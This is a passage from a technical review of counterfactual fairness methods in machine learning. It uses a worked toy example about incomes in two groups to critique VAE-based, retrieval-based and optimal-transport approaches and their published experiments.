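Ana's town shows how that can happen. Suppose the latent keeps a share ρ of the 10,000 gap between the groups:

$$h = U + 10\rho \cdot S$$

The decoder can add the remainder, X = h + 10(1 − ρ)·S, and reconstruct everyone's income perfectly. Ana's latent is 45 for any ρ, so her counterfactual income is 45 + 10(1 − ρ). The VAE returns 49 instead of 55 when ρ = 0.6, and when ρ = 1 it returns 45, the same income a flip would give.

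The KL term penalizes this, because the latents of the two groups no longer fit the same prior. But if the groups are equally large, a ρ of 0.6 lowers the best achievable ELBO by only about 0.04 per person. A slightly better reconstruction of some other feature could offset this loss.

An adversary like GEAR's directly targets the leak of group information into the latents. At ρ = 0.6, it could correctly predict people's groups from their latents 62% of the time, and training would push that accuracy toward the 50% expected by chance.

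Even a perfect adversary doesn't guarantee that the model recovers U. The latent could equal U in group 0 and 100 − U in group 1. Both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so this latent is independent of S and fits the prior as well as U does. The decoder then returns h for group 0 and 110 − h for group 1, which again reconstructs every income perfectly. For Ana in group 1, it returns 110 − 45 = 65.

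Each latent below allows perfect reconstruction:

| Latent | Correct guesses of group from the latent | Ana's counterfactual income |
|---|---|---|
| U + 10·S | 69% | 45 |
| U + 6·S | 62% | 49 |
| U | 50% | 55 |
| U in group 0, 100 − U in group 1 | 50% | 65 |

These errors affect any model trained on the counterfactuals. Suppose a lender uses the score 0.5·X + v·S and chooses v so that everyone gets the same score as their generated counterfactual. With ρ = 0.6, the lender chooses v = −2, which still leaves Ana 3 points behind her true counterfactual. With the mirrored latent, no value of v works for everyone, so the lender can remove all the differences only by giving income no weight, even though 0.5·X − 5·S was already counterfactually fair.

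### Published results on non-identifiability

A counterfactual is *identifiable* if every model that fits the observed data and satisfies the stated assumptions gives the same result for it. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) gives an example much like the mirrored latent. Two models share a variable U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In both, a variable Y equals U when its cause T is 1. When T is 0, Y equals U − 1 in the first model and −U in the second. Both models produce the same data, but for someone with T = 0 and Y = −0.2, the first predicts that Y would have been 0.8 under T = 1, and the second predicts 0.2.

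This happens even though the causal graph is known and there are no hidden common causes. More data would not help, since the two models agree on all possible data.

Counterfactuals can be wrong in many more ways when there are several background factors, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove a general impossibility result for this case. Suppose the bank also records savings, which are normally distributed and unrelated to income within each group, and Ana's savings are one standard deviation above average. Her two latents are a point in a plane. We can rotate the latents of group 1 by any angle without changing their distribution, and the decoder can rotate them back. Depending on the angle, Ana's counterfactual income could be anything from 49 to 71.

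Bad solutions can exist without training finding them. Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, tested whether training finds them by running CEVAE on data with known causal effects. They estimated average effects, which is easier than finding one person's counterfactual.

Some of their results favor CEVAE. They proved that a linear version with a single latent variable finds the correct effect if all relationships are linear, all variables are normally distributed, data is unlimited and optimization is perfect. Larger neural networks also converged to the correct effect in practice. When they added an unnecessary second latent variable to the linear model, some starting values led to a wrong effect with an ELBO indistinguishable from that of the correct solution, but random ones rarely did.

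CEVAE's estimates also failed to converge to the correct effect as the data grew when the hidden cause was binary and the latent was normally distributed. Copying two of the observed features caused another error. The copies doubled the reward for reconstructing those features, so the latent came to represent them instead of the hidden cause. Halving the weight on reconstructing them fixed this. But in semi-synthetic data based on a study of premature infants, no weight gave consistently correct estimates.

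This is worrying for lenders, who often record the same fact in several forms, such as salary, tax paid and monthly deposits. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) likewise reports that CEVAE could not robustly recover the hidden cause in a relatively simple simulated dataset.

Rissanen and Marttinen studied only CEVAE, so GEAR may not fail in the same ways. But GEAR's objective has the same two parts as CEVAE's, plus an adversary that can't detect a mirrored latent.

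### Blurred people and rare groups

VAEs also tend to pull their outputs toward the average. If a VAE treats a fifth of the variance in income as noise, its best reconstruction of each person's income lies a fifth of the way toward their group's mean. Ana's counterfactual income becomes 56, which is close enough. The error is largest for people who are unusual for their group, such as Eva, who earns 85 in group 0 and gets a counterfactual income of 88 instead of 95.

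In the extreme case, called *posterior collapse*, the encoder gives everyone the same latent distribution and the decoder returns the group average. Ana's counterfactual then earns 60, like Eva's and everyone else's. Such records are plausible but contain no information about the person.

Averaging makes less sense for categories. If the latents contain no information about where people live, the decoder outputs probabilities of 10% for district A and 90% for district B for group 1. Choosing the more likely district would put everyone from group 0 in district B. Drawing a district at random from these probabilities would give the right proportions, but the district drawn for Ana would have nothing to do with her.

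Kim and colleagues used VAEs to add mustaches to photographs of celebrities. One standard VAE added the mustache but also turned women into men. CEVAE produced blurry images. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CEVAE training a separate decoder for each value of the attribute, which leaves the mustache decoder with few images of women to learn from.

DCEVAE kept women recognizably female, but it scored only 0.33 on a face-matching test that compared its counterfactuals with the original photographs. It scored 0.98 when the counterfactuals were compared with its own reconstructions of those photographs. The two tests used different thresholds, but the gap suggests that the model lost most of the person's identity when reconstructing the photograph, before making any counterfactual change.

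Tabular data has gaps similar to the lack of women with mustaches. Eva's true counterfactual earns 95, and a dataset with a thousand members of group 1 probably has none who earn that much. The decoder has to extrapolate, and we can't tell from the data whether it does so correctly.

### Adding causal knowledge

Researchers have proposed several fixes, most of which add assumptions. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) adds a causal graph, drawn from domain knowledge, to a VAE. It separates latents that carry sensitive information from those that retain the causal relationships among the other features, and trains predictors on the latter.

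A correct graph prevents some errors, such as changing the year of birth, but it shows only that group membership affects income, not how. The arrow between them is the same whether members of group 1 earn U + 10 or 110 − U.

To exclude the mirrored latent, we need an assumption about the equations. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) proves that a feature's counterfactual is identifiable if the feature's background factor is independent of the feature's causes and the feature either always increases or always decreases with that factor. Everyone then keeps the same percentile when their group changes. Ana is at the 31st percentile of group 0, so her counterfactual value is 55, the 31st percentile of group 1. A decoder that can only increase with h will produce this value if the latent is independent of S.

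The data can't confirm that ranks stay the same. Like optimal transport, an increasing decoder would return 55 even in a town where members of group 1 earn 110 − U. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) treats that assumption as a choice, where requiring an increasing function makes the counterfactual unique, but a modeler with a different conception of the counterfactual can require something else.

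For income, a partial reshuffling of ranks is much more likely than a complete reversal, which is hard to believe. If group membership influences people's occupations, and occupations reward different talents, some people who earn little in one group would have earned a lot in the other.

### Flows and optimal transport

A *normalizing flow* is a network that can run in both directions, so each record corresponds to exactly one set of latents. Encoding loses no information, which removes the blur. But the rotated latents of Ana's income and savings also correspond one to one with records, so invertibility doesn't make the counterfactual unique.

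In *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) extend the idea of keeping ranks to many features at once. They write that earlier deep generative methods without an identification strategy "cannot support causal claims". Their method trains a flow that carries latents to data along a continuous path, seeking the flow with the least total movement.

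For a function f of several background factors, they define monotonicity as

$$\langle f(u_1) - f(u_2),\ u_1 - u_2 \rangle \ge 0$$

which means that moving the factors in some direction never moves the features in the opposite direction. This alone would still permit a rotation of up to 90 degrees. Minimizing movement rules out rotations too, and De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the resulting map is unique for a given distribution of the background factors.

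The proof requires background factors that are independent of the feature's causes, and continuous features whose densities are positive and bounded on a convex region. Ana's district isn't continuous, but De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest adding a little noise in such cases. If ranks then stay the same, Ana remains in district A with probability 1/9. This is one of the two answers from the start of this example, which can't be distinguished using census data. The method gives this answer because it moves as few people as possible.

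### Staying close to the data

Another approach is to penalize unrealistic outputs. Wasif, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, study organizations, such as a bank, an employer and a credit bureau, that hold different information about the same people. Each organization trains a conditional VAE that edits only the features a stated policy allows to change with S. The training loss encourages the VAE to keep unaffected features fixed, make edited features likely under the new value of S, match their distribution to the one found in real people, and hide S from an adversary.

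Matching distributions improves on reconstruction alone. If ρ is 0.6, the generated members of group 1 have an average income of 54, while the real ones average 60, so the loss would detect the leak. It would not detect the mirrored latent, whose outputs have the right distribution. An income of 65 is as likely in group 1 as 55, since both are 5 away from the mean.

Wasif and colleagues make limited causal claims. Their procedure for finding features that respond to S is a screening tool for human review, and they say that it does not identify causes. In their experiments it kept the top 60% of features by score, however many S really affects. They also limit the size of the edits. On German credit data, 0.09% of decisions changed under such edits, compared with 0.68% for the best competing method. This measures stability under small, permitted changes, and a person's true counterfactual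 may be much further from their original data.

The model's representations also retained some information about S. An attacker correctly inferred S from them 57.9% of the time, compared with about 62% for the competing methods. In Ana's town, those rates would correspond to a ρ of 0.4 and 0.6, and to counterfactual incomes of 51 and 49. The comparison with the town gives only a sense of scale, because the attacker examined the representations used for prediction, not the generator's latents.

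### Reporting a range

An auditor can also leave the ambiguity unresolved and report it. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a method for estimating the worst-case error of a learned model's counterfactuals. In their tests, the estimated error was negligible for a model whose counterfactuals were identifiable, and the method gave informative bounds for one whose counterfactuals were not. For Ana, the reported range would have to include both 55 and 65 unless the auditor assumed that ranks stay the same. If a lender would make the same decision across the whole range, it doesn't need to know which value is correct.

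Valério and colleagues similarly address uncertainty about the causal graph by turning the variation between graphs into an interval for the share of decisions that change. The interval depends on what the auditor rules out beforehand. When they forbade a direct effect of S on one feature in their simulation, that feature's counterfactual values did not vary across graphs.

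## Retrieving real people as counterfactuals

Researchers can search the data for a real person who belongs to the other group and is otherwise similar, instead of constructing a counterfactual. A real person can't have an impossible combination of features. They also have real links and often a real outcome, such as whether they repaid a loan, which flipped and generated records lack. But researchers have to define "similar", and the person they find depends on the definition.

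### How CAF works

CAF, the method of Guo, Li and colleagues, starts from a causal graph with five variables:

$$S \rightarrow E \rightarrow G \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$$

G is everything on record about a person, both features and links. Y is the label to predict, such as creditworthiness. Two hidden variables produce G. The *environment* E contains whatever the sensitive attribute S determines, such as height when S is gender. The *content* C, which S doesn't affect, determines Y.

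In this graph, S and Y are unrelated in the population but related among people with the same record. Ana's town has the same pattern. Across the whole town, group is unrelated to U, the background factor behind income, but among people who earn 45, members of group 0 have a U of 45 and members of group 1 have a U of 35. Guo and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict Y from G will therefore make predictions that correlate with S. To avoid this, they split each person's representation h into a content half c and an environment half e, and predict the label from c alone.

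Nothing in the data shows which information belongs in which half, so CAF uses two kinds of match to teach the encoder the difference. An *other-group match* has the same label and the other value of S, so it should have the same content and a different environment. An *other-label match* has the same S and the other label, so it should have the same environment and different content. For person i, the two searches are

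$$\text{other-group: } \arg\min_j \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 \ \text{ with } y_j = y_i,\ s_j \neq s_i$$

$$\text{other-label: } \arg\min_j \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 \ \text{ with } y_j \neq y_i,\ s_j = s_i$$

CAF keeps the 10 nearest people of each kind (K = 10). It compares representations because comparing everyone's features and links directly would take far too much computation.

The searches need a label for everyone, but in these tasks only some people have one. CAF therefore trains the network on the labeled people first and uses its predictions as *pseudo-labels* for the rest. This pre-training also prevents the first matches from depending on a randomly initialized network. CAF then trains the full model, repeating both searches every 10 epochs (passes over the data), and minimizes

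$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pred} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{inv} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{suf}$$

L_pred is the ordinary classification loss for a classifier that receives only c.

The sufficiency loss, L_suf, is meant to keep the encoder from discarding information about the graph. The model estimates the probability of a link between two people as p_ij = σ(h_i · h_j), where σ is the logistic function, and L_suf is the cross-entropy of these estimates on real links and a sample of missing ones. Guo and colleagues conclude from their causal graph that c and e together should be enough to rebuild everything in G. However, L_suf measures only how well the model predicts links, so the encoder can lose features such as income if they help to predict neither links nor labels.

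L_inv, the invariance loss, uses the matches:

$$\mathcal{L}_{inv} = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[d(c_i, c_i^{e_k}) + d(e_i, e_i^{c_k}) + \gamma K\,|\cos(c_i, e_i)|\right]$$

Here d is a distance, c_i^{e_k} is the content of the k-th match from the other group, and e_i^{c_k} is the environment of the k-th match with the other label. Training moves Ana's content closer to that of similar people in group 1, and her environment closer to that of people in group 0 with the other label.

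The cosine term pushes c and e to be perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors can contain the same information. If c = (1 + S, 0) and e = (0, 1 + S), their cosine is zero for everyone, yet either one reveals S. So removing S from the content depends mostly on the other-group matches.

On simulated data, these matches were closer to the true counterfactuals than NIFTY's flips or GEAR's generated records. On other data, any advantage depends on which people the search finds.

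### Matching on income, rank or background

The choice of what to match on is a causal assumption, although Guo and colleagues say retrieval has the advantage of needing no assumptions about how S affects the graph.

Suppose we require Ana's match to agree with her on every recorded feature. The search returns a member of group 1 who earns 45 and lives in district A, and whose record is therefore identical to flipped Ana's. The match is a real person, but her record is still rare in group 1, and she isn't who Ana would have been as a member of that group.

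We could instead match on rank within the group, which gives an income of 55 and is correct if ranks stay the same. The table compares these rules in Ana's town and in a town where members of group 1 earn 110 − U:

| What Ana's match shares with her | Match's income if group 1 earns U + 10 | Match's income if group 1 earns 110 − U |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 45 |
| Rank within the group | 55 | 55 |
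| U | 55 | 65 |

Matching on U is correct in both towns, but nobody records U, and nobody can tell the towns apart by their recorded incomes. Researchers often can't run randomized trials and have to look for counterfactuals in observational data, as Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding Counterfactual Evidences for Node Classification*, but here the observational data don't determine the right match.

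Statisticians have long used matching to estimate the effects of medical treatments and job training. *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Abadie and Imbens, 2004) matches people on *pretreatment* variables, which the treatment can't have affected. A patient's age is a good variable to match on because the drug didn't change it. But someone's sex or race comes before almost everything a bank knows about them, including income, savings and address. Matching on these features therefore holds constant things that sex or race may have changed.

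CAF may avoid this objection because it matches people on learned representations. If training has made c equal to U, the member of group 1 whose content is nearest to Ana's has a U of 45 and earns 55, which is what Ana would have earned in group 1. CAF can therefore return correct counterfactuals if the encoder has already separated content from environment.

However, CAF measures distance on c and e together, even though e should differ. Suppose c is U but e still contains income, and both have equal weight. The search then minimizes (U − 45)² + (U + 10 − 45)², which gives a U of 40 and an income of 50, halfway between the flip and the correct answer. Even if the split is perfect, the search is biased toward members of group 1 whose environment happens to resemble that of group 0.

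The joint distance can also leave training with little signal, because the search selects people whose content is already close and the loss penalizes differences in content. Suppose that c is just income, which reveals people's group 69% of the time. In a large town, Ana's nearest match from the other group also earns 45, so their contents are identical and the invariance loss between them is zero, even though income still reveals group.

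Wang, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Graph Counterfactual Fairness Through Fair Representation Learning*, see a different problem with the representations. Most people's neighbors belong to their own group, which ties each representation to S and, they argue, makes the matches inaccurate. Their method, FDGNN, selects a subgraph around each person with a random walk that is equally likely to step to either group, then searches for matches much as CAF does. The balanced walk makes the matches depend less on who someone's friends are. But Ana might have had different friends as a member of group 1, and balancing her current friends doesn't show who those would have been.

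### The same-label rule

CAF requires matches from the other group to have the same label, which makes sense if S doesn't affect the label. Suppose again that people in Ana's town repay a loan exactly when their U is at least 50, so half of each group repays. A member of group 0 who earns 52 will repay, but a member of group 1 with the same income has a U of 42 and won't. The same-label rule excludes this person. The nearest member of group 1 who repays earns 60, which is close to the correct counterfactual income of 62.

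The rule helps only people near the boundary between labels. If c is income, it does nothing for Ana, whose match still earns 45. Across the town, it reduces the average error in the match's income from 10 to 8.2. But matches can improve during training. The classifier predicts repayment best when c equals U, so the ordinary prediction loss also pushes the encoder toward making c equal U. With labels like these, CAF could plausibly end up with good matches.

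Suppose the label is the bank's past decision, and the bank lent to everyone who earned at least 50. It refused Ana at 45 but would have accepted her at 55, so her true counterfactual has a different label. CAF searches only among members of group 1 whom the bank refused. Requiring the same label excludes the correct counterfactual for the 34% of the town whose group changed the bank's decision.

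Guo and colleagues introduce their search with the example of Sarah, a woman with a low credit score who wonders what it would have been if she were a man. If her score is the label, the search returns only men with the same score, so the answer to her question is fixed in advance. Such matches can be used to train a model on the assumption that only content affects the score, but not to test that assumption.

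Other researchers have noticed the problem with labels but kept the rule. Wang, Chu and colleagues define *labeling bias* as the result of prejudice or discriminatory practices that skew data collection, and they criticize fairness methods that treat the sensitive attribute as the only source of bias. Yet their method, FDGNN, also requires matches to have the same label. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward fair graph neural networks via real counterfactual samples*, object that earlier methods often neglect whether counterfactuals are real. Their method, RFCGNN+, searches for "authentic" ones, adds measures against labeling bias and changes how the network combines information from neighbors. "Authentic" here means plausible, so an authentic match can still have a label that reflects discrimination.

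Labels can also mislead when they are accurate but exist only for some people. A bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to. If it lends to everyone who earns at least 50, its borrowers from group 0 all have a U of at least 50 and repay. Its borrowers from group 1 have a U of at least 40, and only 59% of them repay. Group and repayment are unrelated in the town but strongly related in the bank's records, which contradicts CAF's causal graph. A borrower from group 1 who defaulted also has no match in group 0, because no borrower from that group defaulted.

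One of the datasets Guo and colleagues use has a similar limitation. It covers defendants released on bail between 1990 and 2009, so it excludes anyone a judge kept in jail. If judges applied a stricter standard to one group, released defendants with similar records could differ between groups in ways that nobody recorded.

For people without a real label, CAF uses pseudo-labels, so "same label" means that the model currently predicts the same label for the person and their match. An auditor who counted how often predictions differ between these people and their matches would get zero, whatever the model did. CAF's matches can help with training, but an auditor needs a search that doesn't use the model's own predictions.

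### Searching without recorded sensitive attributes

Many organizations don't record race or are not allowed to use it, so they can't search for someone of another race. *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for this situation, called Fairwos. Fairwos first trains an encoder to predict the label, then treats each number the encoder outputs as a *pseudo-sensitive attribute*. The idea is that people's features and links contain information about S, and that the encoder's outputs capture it.

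For each of these attributes, Fairwos searches for the K nearest people with the same label or pseudo-label and a different value of the attribute. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_U + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{I} \lambda_i D_i + \lVert \lambda \rVert^2$$

where L_U is the classification loss and D_i is the total distance between people's representations and those of their matches on attribute i. The weights λ_i are never negative and add up to 1.

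Wang, Gu and colleagues want an attribute with a large distance D_i to get a large weight λ_i, because they take a large distance as a sign that the attribute strongly affects predictions. But in the formula they derive by minimizing the sum over λ, λ_i shrinks as D_i grows, so Fairwos gives the least weight to the attributes they believe affect predictions most.

The "different value" condition is also a problem, because the encoder outputs real numbers and two people almost never have exactly the same one. Taken literally, the condition excludes hardly anyone, so the search returns the most similar person with the same label, who will often belong to the same group.

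Even an ideal pseudo-sensitive attribute gives mixed results. In Ana's town, district identifies the group correctly 90% of the time, and Wang, Gu and colleagues use postal codes as an example of a stand-in for race. Suppose we look for a match for Ana in district B who earns 45. Group 0 has more members than group 1 at that income, so the match has only a 77% chance of belonging to group 1. Even a match from group 1 would still have the wrong income.

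Fairwos has two fairness theorems, but neither provides much assurance. One adapts NIFTY's bound on how far a representation can move when one attribute changes by 1. The proof assumes that nothing else changes and that the neighbors contribute nothing to the difference. A flipped copy of Ana keeps her neighbors, but a retrieved person has different features and neighbors, so the bound doesn't cover the people Fairwos retrieves.

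The other theorem limits what a prediction can reveal about S to the sum of what the representation reveals about each pseudo-sensitive attribute separately. This limit doesn't hold in general. For example, two binary attributes could each be 1 half the time in both groups, but always agree in group 1 and always disagree in group 0. A representation that records only whether they agree would then reveal S completely but nothing about either attribute separately.

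### Overlap and imperfect matches

A search can succeed only if the other group contains similar people. Abadie and Imbens state this condition, called *overlap*, for treatments. With S in place of the treatment, it requires that for some fixed η > 0,

$$\eta < P(S = 1 \mid X = x) < 1 - \eta$$

for almost every combination of features x. Among people with Ana's income and district, 3.9% belong to group 1, assuming the groups are equally large. Among people in district A who earn 25, only about one in 180 does. The share keeps falling toward zero as income falls, so no η works for the whole town.

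Overlap depends on what we match on. In Ana's town, U has the same distribution in both groups, so each person has as many matches on U in group 1 as in group 0. CAF's causal graph implies that content also has the same distribution in both groups. Matching on content alone would therefore have no overlap problem, but adding the environment to the distance creates one.

With good overlap, matches are still inexact in a finite dataset. Abadie and Imbens prove that the typical distance between a person and their nearest match shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/k), where N is the number of people and k is the number of continuous features:

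| Continuous features (k) | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The result omits constants, so 0.50 doesn't mean half a standard deviation. More data helps little, since with ten features a bank needs about a thousand times as many customers to halve the distance. Features with a few categories don't slow the rate, although matches on them can also be inexact in small samples.

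These errors don't simply cancel out when we average over many people, because the nearest match tends to lie on the side where the other group has more members. Abadie and Imbens find that matching on several continuous features can therefore leave a bias in the estimated average effect that shrinks more slowly than the sampling error as the sample grows.

Eva earns 85 in group 0 and would have earned 95 in group 1. Suppose we already know to look for an income of 95, and the data contain a thousand members of group 1. The richest of them typically earns about 92, but if we follow CAF and take the ten nearest people, their average income is about 87. Using ten matches instead of one makes almost no difference for Ana, because her ten nearest all earn within about 0.15 of 55. Like the VAEs in the previous section, retrieval therefore pulls unusual people toward the average.

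CAF always returns the ten nearest people, however far away they are. One remedy is to set a maximum distance and report how many people have no match within it. Eva would then have no counterfactual, but the auditor would know that.

### Rewired links and blended people

Some methods start from real people but build an artificial counterfactual from them. Fair-ICD, by Wo and colleagues, gives people new neighbors. If Ana has a link to Ben and both belong to group 0, it replaces this link with one from Ana to Ben's match, the member of group 1 whose recorded features are closest to his. The match doesn't need to have the same label as Ben, which avoids the problems described above. Fair-ICD leaves links between the groups unchanged.

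On a Slovak social network with region as S, this increased the average number of neighbors from the other region from 0.73 to 8.13, out of 16.53 in total, but 8,183 of the 66,569 users still had no neighbor from the other region. Because some people have no high-quality match, Wo and colleagues train a small network to predict the average features of a person's rewired neighbors from that person's own features, and add its output to everyone's record. Like GEAR, the method uses an adversary trained to predict S.

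The search uses the network's 266 recorded features. If these were all continuous and unrelated, having ten times as many users would bring the matches less than 1% closer. But real features overlap in what they measure, and many take only a few values, so extra users would probably help more than that.

Better matches can also make Ana's counterfactual neighborhood less realistic. A graph network's first layer typically averages the features of someone's neighbors. If Ben's match has exactly the same features as Ben apart from S, replacing him changes nothing in Ana's average except the share of neighbors in each group. If all her neighbors have such matches, her neighborhood in the rewired graph still has the incomes and addresses of group 0, whereas her true counterfactual would probably have had neighbors with other incomes, in another district.

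FairGB, which Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) propose in *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, blends people instead. For each person in the training data it picks a partner, either with the same label and the other value of S or with the other label and the same S. These are CAF's two rules, but FairGB picks at random among everyone who qualifies and doesn't look for similar people. It then creates a new record:

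$$x_{mix} = \lambda x_i + (1 - \lambda) x_j, \qquad y_{mix} = \lambda y_i + (1 - \lambda) y_j$$

with a random λ between 0 and 1. The new person's neighbors are a sample from the neighbors of both parents.

Suppose that the label is repayment and FairGB pairs Ana with a random member of group 1 who won't repay. Such partners earn 52 on average, so an equal blend of the two records has an income of about 48.5. Its district is half A and half B, and if the records include S, its group is also split evenly. This record is less realistic than a flipped or VAE-generated one by the standard that Guo and colleagues apply to those methods.

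FairGB instead aims to balance how much different groups contribute to training. Li, Dong and colleagues attribute much of the unfairness to groups that contribute too little, and they report that even plain reweighting can compete with elaborate fairness methods. Blending evens out the combinations of group and label, and additional weights then balance how strongly each combination influences the model. The researchers prove that S and the label are statistically independent when the data is balanced.

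That statement is about groups and doesn't imply counterfactual fairness. In Ana's town, S and repayment are independent before any blending, but under a single income threshold of 50, 34% of people still get a different decision from their counterfactuals. In FairGB's description, "counterfactual" refers to how the method chooses partners, and its records shouldn't be read as estimates of who anyone would have been.

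### Pairing whole groups

Nearest-neighbor searches match each person separately, so many people can share a match while others are never anyone's match. Matching the two groups all at once avoids this. Suppose three members of group 0 earn 40, 50 and 60, and three members of group 1 earn 50, 60 and 70. The nearest matches for group 0 are 50, 50 and 60, and the person who earns 70 is left over. If everyone must have a different partner and we minimize the total squared distance, the pairs are 40 with 50, 50 with 60 and 60 with 70. Each member of group 0 is then matched with someone who earns 10 more, as they should be in Ana's town.

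This is a small case of optimal transport, which *FlipTest* uses to audit classifiers. The result depends on how we measure distance. With plain distance instead of squared distance, pairing 40 with 70 and leaving the other two at 50 and 60 gives a total of 30, the same as moving everyone by 10. *FlipTest* uses squared distance because it gave reliable results, and says there are no easy answers about which people count as similar.

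*FlipTest* also found exact pairing too slow for large datasets, and exact pairing doesn't provide partners for people outside the data. The paper therefore trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns records of one group into records of the other while a second network tries to distinguish the generated records from real ones. A penalty on the distance between input and output keeps the changes small. Each person's partner is then a generated counterfactual rather than a real person, and the distribution of these counterfactuals should match that of the other group.

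An auditor feeds both records to the classifier and collects everyone whose decision changes into two *flipsets*. The negative flipset contains people who were refused while their partners were accepted, and the positive flipset contains those who were accepted while their partners were refused. In Ana's town, a single income threshold of 50 puts 34% of group 0 in the negative flipset and nobody in the positive one. The rule from the first section that accepts group 0 at 50 or above and group 1 below 60 puts half of group 0 in each, so the two flipsets cancel out in ΔSP even though together they contain everyone in group 0.

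Comparing the people in the two flipsets can show what a model responds to. In a simulated hiring dataset that records only hair length and work experience, the women who did better than their male partners tended to have much longer hair than those who did worse. *FlipTest* presents such patterns as a starting point for further investigation and doesn't claim to show that gender caused the decisions.

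With a single feature, optimal transport with squared distance amounts to matching on rank. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends rank matching to decisions that repeat over time. Its motivating example is a 12-week program for patients at risk of misusing opioid painkillers. Each week, based partly on a patient's self-reported pain, an algorithm chose a short automated call, a longer automated call or a call from a counselor. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which Hispanic American patients often reported fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. An algorithm that treated such reports as accurate could give these patients fewer calls from counselors.

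Their method estimates a patient's rank on each variable and looks up the value at the same rank in the other group. From the second week on, it ranks patients among those with the same previous state and treatment. It then looks up the counterfactual value using the *counterfactual* previous state, so an effect of S in week one carries over into week two.

The algorithm then bases its decisions on a patient's values under every possible S. In Ana's town, the lender would see the pair (45, 55) both for Ana and for a member of group 1 who earns 55, because the two have the same U. Since the pair doesn't depend on the group someone actually belongs to, any decision rule that uses only such pairs is counterfactually fair.

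Zhang and colleagues prove that these values are correct if each variable always increases with a single background factor of its own. This assumption is weaker than the one in Ana's town, where group membership adds a fixed amount to everyone's income, because it allows the gap to differ between low and high earners. But it still requires that ranks don't change, the same untestable assumption that made the previous section's decoders identifiable.

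Rank matching also requires the two groups in the data to be comparable. The bank that lends to everyone who earns at least 50 keeps records only of its borrowers. A borrower from group 0 who earns 55 is at the 38th percentile of that group's borrowers. The 38th percentile of group 1's borrowers is an income of about 59.5, but the correct counterfactual income is 65. The bank's threshold removes more low earners from group 0 than from group 1, so the same rank no longer corresponds to the same U, even though ranks in the town as a whole stay the same.

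## Experiments in which the true counterfactual is known

Researchers can check whether a counterfactual is correct only in a simulation, where they know the equations and everyone's background factors. They can then compare a flipped, generated or retrieved record with the true one, or compute δCF from the true counterfactuals.

Ma et al. and Guo et al. each simulated a graph of 2,000 people to test their own method. Researchers working with text and medical images have compared types of counterfactual more directly.

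### GEAR on its own data

Ma and colleagues put 40% of people in group 1 and gave each person i a vector Z_i of 50 background factors, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Everything else follows from these equations:

$$X_i = (\text{25 entries of } Z_i) + S_i \cdot v$$

$$P(\text{link between } i \text{ and } j) = \sigma(\cos(Z_i, Z_j) + 0.01 \cdot [S_i = S_j])$$

$$\text{score}_i = w \cdot Z_i + 0.5 \cdot \bar{S}_i$$

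X_i contains the recorded features, v is a fixed random vector and σ is the logistic function. The bracket equals 1 if two people belong to the same group and 0 otherwise. In the score, w is a vector of random weights and S̄_i is the average of S over the person and their neighbors. People with an above-average score get the label 1.

S affects the features so strongly that the 25 features together identify a person's group about 99% of the time. A flip leaves out this entire effect. But S hardly affects the labels. Moving a person and all their neighbors from group 0 to group 1 adds 0.5 to a score whose standard deviation is about 7. A model that relied only on the background factors could therefore be both accurate and fair.

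The effect of S on links is unclear. The formula gives every pair at least a 27% chance of a link, which would produce more than 500,000 links, but the graph has 4,120. The published description must leave out a step.

| Method | Accuracy | ΔSP | δCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 0.712 | 0.053 | 0.172 |
| NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 0.664 | 0.048 | 0.147 |
| GEAR | 0.718 | 0.064 | 0.002 |
| GEAR with flips instead of generated records | 0.720 | 0.069 | 0.006 |
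| GEAR without any counterfactuals | 0.729 | 0.116 | 0.012 |

GEAR's predictions for people and their true counterfactuals differed in about 2 cases per 1,000, compared with 147 per 1,000 for NIFTY. NIFTY's small improvement over plain GraphSAGE was within the noise.

The generator can't explain most of the gap between GEAR and NIFTY, because GEAR did almost as well with flipped counterfactuals. Even without counterfactuals, GEAR changed only 12 predictions in 1,000. One possible reason is that GEAR works on small subgraphs and NIFTY doesn't.

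### CAF on its own data

Guo and colleagues draw S and the label Y independently of each other. They then draw each person's content c from a normal distribution centered on Y, and their environment e from one centered on S. The recorded features are a random mixture of the two plus noise:

$$x_i = W[c_i, e_i] + b_i$$

Whether two people are linked depends on how similar their content c and environment e are. Changing someone's S from 0 to 1 adds 1 to every entry of e and leaves c and Y unchanged. The researchers then recompute the features and links with the same noise.

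In CAF's causal graph, content determines the label, but the simulation draws the label first. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite order would be better and argue that an optimal classifier would recover the same labels from the content. This is only approximately true, because the two content distributions overlap.

The independent draws matter more because they mean that S can't affect the label, so everyone has the same label as their true counterfactual. CAF's same-label rule therefore never excludes the true counterfactual on this data. Labels like the bank's past decisions in Ana's town would be a harder test.

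On this graph, CAF had the best predictions, the smallest gaps between groups and the lowest δCF. GEAR, which was almost perfect on its own simulation, did not consistently beat other methods.

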